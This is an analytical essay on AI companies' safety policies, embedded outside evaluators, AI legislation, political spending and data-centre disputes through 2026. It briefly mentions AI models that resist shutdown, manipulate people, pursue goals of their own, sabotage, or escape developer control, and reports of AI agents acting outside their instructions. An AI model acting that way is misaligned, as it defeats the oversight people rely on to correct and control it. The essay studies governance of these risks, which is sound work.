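Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its "if-then" commitments required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if a model became capable of, say, helping someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

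Even that version had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace it through later revisions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, set a much weaker condition. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers still thought the pause was unconditional.

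OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. The exception is plainly a response to competition, and public opinion has no part in it.

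In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it couldn't reduce the danger. The promise would not apply if a competitor's model already offered the same dangerous help. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its own framework was stricter in some ways, since it added the dangers of models that manipulate people or resist being shut down. Google attributed the changes to lessons from earlier versions and work with outside experts. It also presented some costly protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would achieve little if only one company adopted them.

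Elon Musk's xAI published a draft policy in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and published it in August. One condition for releasing a model was that it lie less than half the time on a test of honesty, which is a lenient standard. Both xAI and Meta had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a policy, and that promise explains the timing of their documents better than any change in public mood.

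### How the policies scored at the end of 2025

By then twelve companies had such policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. These covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

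Nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods, so low scores are not very surprising. It may be fairer to compare AI companies with each other. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, where companies could most easily adopt practices from other industries. For instance, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

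The vague wording matters most for credibility. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and often didn't make clear who would make the final decision. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found that revisions had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. When a company keeps no log of its changes, outsiders have trouble telling sensible corrections from weakened commitments.

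The scores rate companies' written policies, so a careful company that writes little down would score badly, while one that ignores its own well-written procedures would score well. The ranking also predates the rewrite in which Anthropic, the top-scoring company, removed its most demanding promise.

### Anthropic gives up the pause

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite, version 3.0. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove the risk was high. Second, US politics had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision also reflected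 "heightened competition".

In this explanation, Anthropic mentioned "public trust" only once, in a list of things it wanted to base its discussions with government on, and did not mention public hostility.

Under the new policy, Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards whatever competitors do, but the stricter ones it once promised for later models are now mostly recommendations for the industry. It promised to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it said were not "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the overall danger from its models. It also promised to try to match any competitor whose protections are more effective, if it can do so at similar cost.

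On February 10, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in a document how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, just as the threshold was about to matter, version 3.0 of its policy dropped it and kept only a higher one, for AI that compresses two years of progress into a single year. That timing will interest anyone suspicious of the rewrite, although Anthropic had already done much of the required work in a published report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model.

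Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also noted that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Mowshowitz was less forgiving and wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

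If Anthropic was never going to pause, rewriting the policy may have hurt people who relied on the promise without making the world much more dangerous. One critic, in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. The comparison fails if the company can release itself from the policy. People who heard such assurances were among the few members of the public who read safety policies closely, and they will probably trust the next promise less.

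Anthropic made smaller changes in the spring. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, as any company is. Version 3.2 was more useful because it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. DeepMind's health panel had lacked that protection, since an executive had the final say over new members.

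### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what other labs did (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

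Anthropic first gave internal access to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be "publicly accountable" but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. It said evaluators could see that material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR staff with company equipment and workspace. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

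OpenAI announced its arrangement on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers four organisations, each with a narrower task.

| Evaluator | Access | What it can publish | What the lab can hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff, with access like an employee's | Its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto | Information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model designs |
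| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR, at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Its own findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Its own report, on released models only | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
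| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask the evaluators to delay publication. Apollo's staff can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential. The right gives readers some protection because they will at least know that something is missing.

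Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal models. This is a serious restriction, because a lab may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, and outsiders know least about the model during that time. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

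Mowshowitz concludes that these terms fall short of Altman's September pledge, although he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. OpenAI says the programme fulfils a different promise, made in the weaker White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories, including Anthropic, agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Transluce expects to begin its next assessment in early 2027. If that assessment comes with the broader access they have discussed, OpenAI may only be late in meeting the September pledge.

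### What METR could not show

METR's first assessment under the new arrangement tested how open Anthropic would be about a sensitive subject, how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data over eleven weeks from August 12. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

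Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and list what was missing, though some redactions were hard even to describe. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

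The report also states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That sounds much broader than the terms announced in October, when Anthropic promised to require redactions only in "narrow" categories fixed beforehand (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). The work began two months before that announcement, so older terms may have applied. If the next report includes the same sentence, the October promise will look weaker.

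Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is plausible. Competitors would value a method for speeding up AI research, and anyone who thinks the AI race is already too fast should want such a method kept secret. This makes it hard to conclude that the redactions were meant to avoid a public reaction. But the public would also have reason to be alarmed by evidence that AI was helping to build its successors, and a company worried about that could give the same explanation.

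Giving evaluators more access may also lead to more redaction. For an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, evaluators examined models used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They reported that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to their conclusions. They had less access in that exercise and could publish nearly everything important.

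METR used its new access to write *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the document a company files before listing its shares in the United States, that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this "on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests that METR's criticism had some effect, though Anthropic may have been about to say so anyway.

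The consequences of reaching this threshold were mild. Williams and Freund explain that under version 3.0, Anthropic has to pursue the relevant goals in a roadmap that it writes itself.

### How credible the promises are now

Outsiders can check more than they could in 2023, when a company's own web pages were the only evidence. This helps only if people believe the evaluators. Gyges argues that they shouldn't, since METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Under the standards for financial auditors, some METR staff might have to withdraw. Yet METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on an important question, which Vale's paid auditors never did. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, whose business is helping companies use AI. The two companies each expect to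 invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators.

AI companies face little legal penalty for breaking a safety promise. California can now fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own safety policy, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law may encourage companies to promise less so that they can avoid the fine. The other consequences are reputational. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) sets out a political scientist's definition of accountability, which requires a body that can observe conduct, demand an explanation and impose consequences. METR can observe companies' conduct and, to some extent, demand explanations, but it has no power to impose consequences.

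At least at Anthropic, it has become difficult to drop a safety commitment quietly, because the company posts every past version of its policy and marks the changes in most of the recent ones. It can still easily drop one openly, and it revised the policy four times between February and May 2026. It could also end METR's access at any time, as Google ended DeepMind's review panel, and the evaluators would have no contract with the public to enforce.

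California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety policies, so having one is no longer much evidence that a lab is exceeding the law. Promises that went beyond the law when the labs made them in 2023 may no longer do so in 2026. Embedded evaluators do go beyond legal requirements, which is a reason to take them more seriously than another policy document.

### What drove the changes

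Competition best explains why labs weakened their commitments. Anthropic cited it directly, OpenAI built its exception around it, and it fits the evidence from pulp mills, where companies wouldn't bear large costs that their rivals avoided. A long pause is about the most expensive promise a lab can make. But competition also produced a stronger promise in September, when Altman matched Amodei's pledge. Labs seem willing to copy each other's safety measures when these are cheap, and providing a few desks for visitors costs much less than delaying a model.

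Law probably had a smaller effect. It made safety policies compulsory but set few rules on when a lab must stop, so it can explain why companies keep publishing the policies but not why the commitment to pause disappeared. Government pressure may better explain the evaluators' role, given the accord with the White House.

Investors could have pushed Anthropic to loosen its safety policy or to tighten it. A company about to sell shares has reason to drop a promise that might one day halt its main business, but also reason to show that someone outside has examined its risks. False statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, which encourages the kind of candour Anthropic showed when it told investors about its safety threshold. The filing does not show that investors demanded any change in policy.

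Older securities filings list public reaction to AI as a business risk. Alphabet, Google's parent, warned in its annual report for 2018 that products using AI could raise ethical and legal problems that damage its brands and reduce demand. Microsoft, later OpenAI's biggest backer, warned the same year that its reputation could suffer if its AI became controversial because of effects on privacy, employment or human rights. Both warnings came years before most of the rise in public concern. Lawyers include such warnings to protect a company from shareholders who might later complain that nobody told them of a risk, so the warnings reveal little about what executives fear. But they do show that the companies knew early on that people might turn against AI over data as well as jobs.

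If the accounts of the "mast" are right, employees had the clearest stake in the old pause commitment, but they didn't save it. In February 2026, the month it rewrote the policy, Anthropic also expanded the channels through which staff can report breaches of it, which may have been partly meant to reassure them.

General concern about AI among Americans rose mainly between 2022 and 2023, and the first frontier safety policies appeared in the second half of 2023. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could have caused both. The case that public hostility influenced these policies is weakest for the period when companies loosened them. Concern stayed high while OpenAI added its exception and Anthropic dropped its pause, so that level of hostility was not enough to preserve either commitment.

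Public pressure may have contributed more to the labs' decision to admit outside evaluators in autumn 2026. From late August, news broke every week or two of AI agents acting outside their instructions, and Сизов reports that these incidents strengthened calls for independent checks. METR had started work at Anthropic on August 12, before these stories, so they can't explain how that work began, but they could explain why both chief executives made public pledges in September. If so, the labs were responding to alarm about what their models had done, which a company can address by bringing in evaluators. METR's report would not help an author whose books a lab had copied, because the evaluators were not there to investigate where the training data came from.

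## AI legislation and the companies' political spending

Unlike evaluators such as METR, legislators can impose penalties, so AI companies have good reason to care who the legislators are and what laws they write. In 2025 and 2026 the companies lobbied governors, drafted bills and funded election campaigns. Critics have accused both sides of regulatory capture, the companies that resist regulation and Anthropic, which often supports it.

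### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for accusations of regulatory capture. Accusers should say what the public interest is, clearly enough that others could show the answer to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. They should also show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that a company had a motive or gained from the result isn't enough.

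Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the industry's new federal regulator. Olney wrote that the regulator satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision while supervising very little. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected the railways to capture the regulator, though scholars have often cited it as evidence that they did. The letter is still a good description of what an unpopular industry might want.

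Older theories of regulatory capture mostly concerned companies using regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Federal preemption can have this effect. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two US banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss are more reluctant to call it capture when an elected legislature weakens a rule, because voters can replace legislators.

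Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, studied how AI companies try to influence US policy by interviewing congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other experts. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel, meaning that companies shape which problems policymakers discuss, for instance by warning that regulation would make America lose its race with China. Experts named direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and donations and gifts in only 4, but the big AI election committees did not exist yet.

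In nine interviews, experts discussed the control of information, which usually meant withholding it. One example was companies not disclosing what was in their training data. Such secrecy can also be a way of influencing policy, because legislators will find it hard to regulate a practice they know little about.

Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured US AI policy, although many worried about its influence. They mainly feared weak laws or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought rules would hardly matter as a barrier to entry when training a model costs billions of dollars. Interviews like these are good evidence of the tactics companies use but weak evidence of whether those tactics work.

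*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 established patterns of influence in news coverage of major AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The university's article compares these methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. A company can copy the tobacco industry's methods and still fail to change policy, so showing capture also requires evidence that policy changed as a result.

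### What the labs supported and opposed

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Meta called the signed law a positive step, a month after announcing a committee to spend money on California elections.

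SB 53 mostly required things that Anthropic already did, so supporting it committed the company to few changes. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law because this spares them new costs and forces competitors to catch up. Such laws can still benefit the public, because a company can't drop a legal duty on its own as it could a voluntary commitment.

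Anthropic helped shape AI bills as well as endorsing them. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises a long December 2026 post in which Dario Amodei described this work in reply to a critic. By his account, in 2024 he personally drafted several alternative structures for SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom later vetoed, wrote most of the company's letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor. He said he had expected a veto unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He also said that after SB 53 became law, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He believes the company played a key part in passing Illinois's law, which he considers the strongest in the country.

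Many readers were angry, and one asked why the head of a private AI company should be designing American law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally that public anxiety about AI and data privacy pushes lawmakers to act quickly, and that because they know little about the technology, they turn for help to large companies with interests of their own. Hostility could then lead to capture even if legislators sincerely want strict rules. But under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a law that serves the public isn't captured merely because a company helped write it. Even a well-drafted law would leave open the reader's question, which is about legitimacy.

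New York's RAISE Act comes closer to meeting the standard. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, and the technology industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to change it. The version she agreed to in December dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. If the public interest includes being able to stop a dangerous release, the changes moved the law away from that interest and toward what the industry wanted.

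It is harder to show that lobbying caused the move, because Hochul also wanted New York's rules to resemble California's, and President Trump had just ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Even if lobbying was the main cause, Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, provided the law does more good than no law would. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version while asking for a federal law.

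Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI has separate chapters on copyright and on safety, so a company could accept one and refuse the other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025, and Meta refused all of it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

The companies also disagreed about federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the ban. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state rules, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to pass the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump's order in December 2025 told federal officials to fight state laws in court, but only Congress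 or the courts can override them. Congress does not appear to have passed a general override by early December 2026, so the companies that wanted one have at most attempted corrosive capture (weakening regulation for the industry's benefit) without achieving it.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess labs and their models. Labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours.

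Registration is a weaker requirement than a licence, which an evaluator would have to qualify for and could lose. The rule on payment would prevent a crude bribe, but an evaluator, like Vale's dam auditors, might still want the lab to hire it again.

Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A federal judge, rather than an agency, would decide whether to block the model, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

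The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. If a model has a 2% chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people over the next three years, the expected toll is 200 deaths, four times the bill's threshold, but a judge could reasonably find that the danger was not imminent. By the time it was, someone might already have copied the model or used it.

One argument for requiring a judge is that an official who can block a model at will can also punish a company for its politics. A court in California had found two months earlier that the government had done something similar to Anthropic. After that experience, Anthropic may sincerely think that courts protect the public as well as the company.

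The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. California's SB 53 requires both, so Anthropic seemed to be offering to give up part of a law it had supported. A single national rule is easier to follow than fifty state ones, but the public benefits only if the national rule is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. He argues that the draft might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. He also argues that Congress seemed unusually willing to act, and that a weak law could use up that willingness and prevent a stronger one. This objection resembles the economists' theory of pre-emption.

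Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that some congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill. He said the draft left out some things that Anthropic ultimately wanted, partly because its newest ideas were not ready. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that when a company circulates a bill, it tells Congress what it is asking for, so later negotiations will start from there. That seems right, especially when legislators expect that company to be the strictest.

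*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that within days Anthropic called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Amodei went further in his December post, calling the override too broad and saying the team should not have made the text look like a complete bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read it himself. He explained that it had never been a serious attempt to pass a law, and that he would have read a real bill closely and probably published it. His account makes the draft look less like a plot, but it is not very reassuring about how the company handles legislation.

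凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reports that Amodei now says Anthropic will support measures including compulsory testing and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and powers to delay or block dangerous models. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, which is nearly the opposite of the position on state laws that critics objected to in October.

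The draft doesn't meet the standard for capture because it changed no law. If Congress had passed it, Anthropic's part would have been easy to document, and the argument would have been about whether the public was worse off. The public probably would have been worse off than under the FRONTIER Act. Whether it would have been worse off than with no federal law would depend mostly on which state laws the draft overrode.

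Anthropic retreated mainly because of pressure from AI safety advocates, not the general public. These advocates were few, but they could read a bill closely, and much of Anthropic's reputation depends on them. Their complaint was not about books or chat records.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two largest super PAC networks had opposing goals.

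| Network | Main backers | What it wants | Money reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025; just over $20 million left after the elections |
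| Public First | Anthropic, through an associated nonprofit; Dario Amodei ($1 million) | Stronger safeguards | About $15 million on one New York primary |
| Meta's committees | Meta | State politicians friendly to the AI industry | $65 million planned for 2026, according to The New York Times that February |

Most of these figures come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Stan estimates that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats. Sledge (2026) reports Amodei's gift in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of federal election records.

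By Sledge's count, the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not win a clear victory on policy.

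An early advertisement from Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, citing the data-analysis company's work for the immigration authorities. Bores said he had left Palantir over that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, had co-founded the company. The network evidently thought that New York Democrats would respond more to an attack about surveillance than to a defence of the AI industry. An AI group thus used public anger over data practices against a politician who wanted to regulate AI.

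After the New York primary, the networks became more cautious. In late October Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Observers told him that the committees had realised how unpopular AI was. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

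Committees can improve their apparent success by backing candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes an example from the main cryptocurrency network, which said that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. They won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only ten of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI committees together lost nine of the first twelve competitive general-election races to have a result. About two thirds of the $250 million came from crypto, so those losses are a poor measure of how voters treated AI's candidates.

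Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, although the two networks disagreed about regulation. Democrats won control of Congress in the same election, which could explain many of these defeats, so voters may not have been judging AI at all. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres contributed to the Democrats' success. If so, hostility to AI affected who will write the next safety law, although people were angry about the data centres rather than the AI models.

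Much of this money can be traced because super PACs have to name their donors. Nonprofits generally don't have to, but Anthropic announced its gifts to the nonprofit linked to Public First, and Reuters reported one of $20 million in July. Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit couldn't spend the money on elections, although this may have less effect than it seems, since the gift could free other donors' money for campaigning.

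Leading the Future's spending is harder to trace than its funding. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), the network routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The arrangement, as described, would hide only who finally received the money. Researchers have found that boycotted companies turn to political activity that is harder to trace. Here, however, the biggest donors were public from the start, perhaps because the network wanted politicians to know how much it could spend.

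### Data centres, where the public can refuse

A company usually needs a permit to build a data centre, so residents, unlike authors, can object early in the project, which is when mining companies made their largest concessions.

On July 14, 2026, Governor Hochul signed an executive order pausing construction of very large data centres in New York for up to a year, the first statewide moratorium in the country. The legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium, but Hochul chose to act separately, according to Hughes's *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (2026). The order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). In November, voters across the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

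Secrecy has made some of these disputes worse. Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, so residents may learn about a project late and without knowing which company will use it. In Tucson, Arizona, officials had signed such agreements over Project Blue, a proposal that county records linked to Amazon. The city council unanimously rejected the project in August 2025, but the developer then pursued it outside the city's control.

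Companies have responded with much more generous offers. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising residents' bills, to put back more water than it used, and not to ask for cuts in local property taxes. The next month, Anthropic promised to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centres. These promises are fairly credible because regulators can examine electricity charges and a town can write the terms into a contract.

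None of these concessions concerned the safety of AI models or the data used to train them. New York's pause had similar limits. CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* says the pause was meant to let officials write guidelines that protect residents and the environment, and ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) mentions the electricity grid.

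Before granting a lab a building permit, a town could in principle require it to let outsiders test its models. The town has little reason to do so, because its residents would bear all the noise and only a tiny share of the risk from a dangerous model. The town would also need someone able to judge the tests, and the company could take its jobs and taxes to a town that asked only for cheaper electricity. A state has more bargaining power and expertise. New York had both a moratorium and an AI safety law by the summer of 2026, but it dealt with them separately.

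## How to tell commitment, secrecy and capture apart

In most of these disputes, companies gave ground on whatever people were complaining about and changed little else.

| Case | What people objected to | Who could impose a cost | What the company did | Did it last? | Did it reach a hazard the public can't see? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pulp mills: odour | Smell | Residents, at permit hearings | Paid $13 million for odour control | Yes, when researchers visited | No |
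| Pulp mills: dioxin | Poison in shellfish and paper goods | British Columbia's government, European buyers | Cut chlorinated discharges | Yes, under a legal limit | Yes |
| Brumadinho | 272 deaths | Investors | Agreed to a standard for dams | Partly, with 67% of ICMM members' facilities complying in 2025 | Yes |
| DeepMind's hospital app | Use of patients' records | The Information Commissioner, hospitals | Published contracts and worked with outside reviewers | Hospitals kept their contractual rights, but the reviewers went | Only risks in using an app that had no AI |
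| Zoom and Adobe | Possible AI training on customers' content | Customers | Ruled out most such training | Not known | No |
| Anthropic's books | Piracy, and later the destruction of books | Authors, in court | Kept quiet, then settled for $1.5 billion | Appeals are pending | No |
| Anthropic's military limits | Officials objected to the limits themselves | The Pentagon | Kept the limits | Yes, at a high price | Partly, since one limit concerned unreliable autonomous weapons |
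| OpenAI's military contract | Possible surveillance of Americans | Users and staff | Tightened the wording within days | Outsiders can't check | No |
| Frontier safety policies | AI in general | Competitors, more than the public | Weakened promises to pause, later admitted evaluators | The pause promise didn't, and the evaluators are new | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Weak federal rules | AI safety advocates | Said it would rewrite the bill | Too early to say | Yes |
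| Data centres | Electricity, water and noise | Towns, states and voters | Offered to cover extra electricity costs | Too early to say | No |

Outside pressure clearly affected how a hidden hazard was handled in three of these cases: dioxin, the dams and the draft bill. In each, people who could impose consequences could already see the hazard. Chemists had measured dioxin, a camera had filmed the dam collapsing, and safety advocates could see what a clause about "imminent" danger would do. The safety policies also concern hidden hazards, but competition explains most of what happened to those policies.

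None of the disputes over data led a company to promise new tests for serious dangers in its AI models. But these are well-documented cases rather than a random sample, and a company could have strengthened its safety work after a data dispute without saying why.

The cases differ most in how long the concessions lasted. Equipment, laws and contracts with other organisations have lasted longer than arrangements the company could end by itself.

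The table records what companies did, but their actions alone don't establish their motives. A lab might admit evaluators because it wants people to believe its promises, because it hopes to prevent a law, or because a competitor did so first.

### What to look for

| Points to | Sign | Where to look | What would count against it | Likeliest false reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
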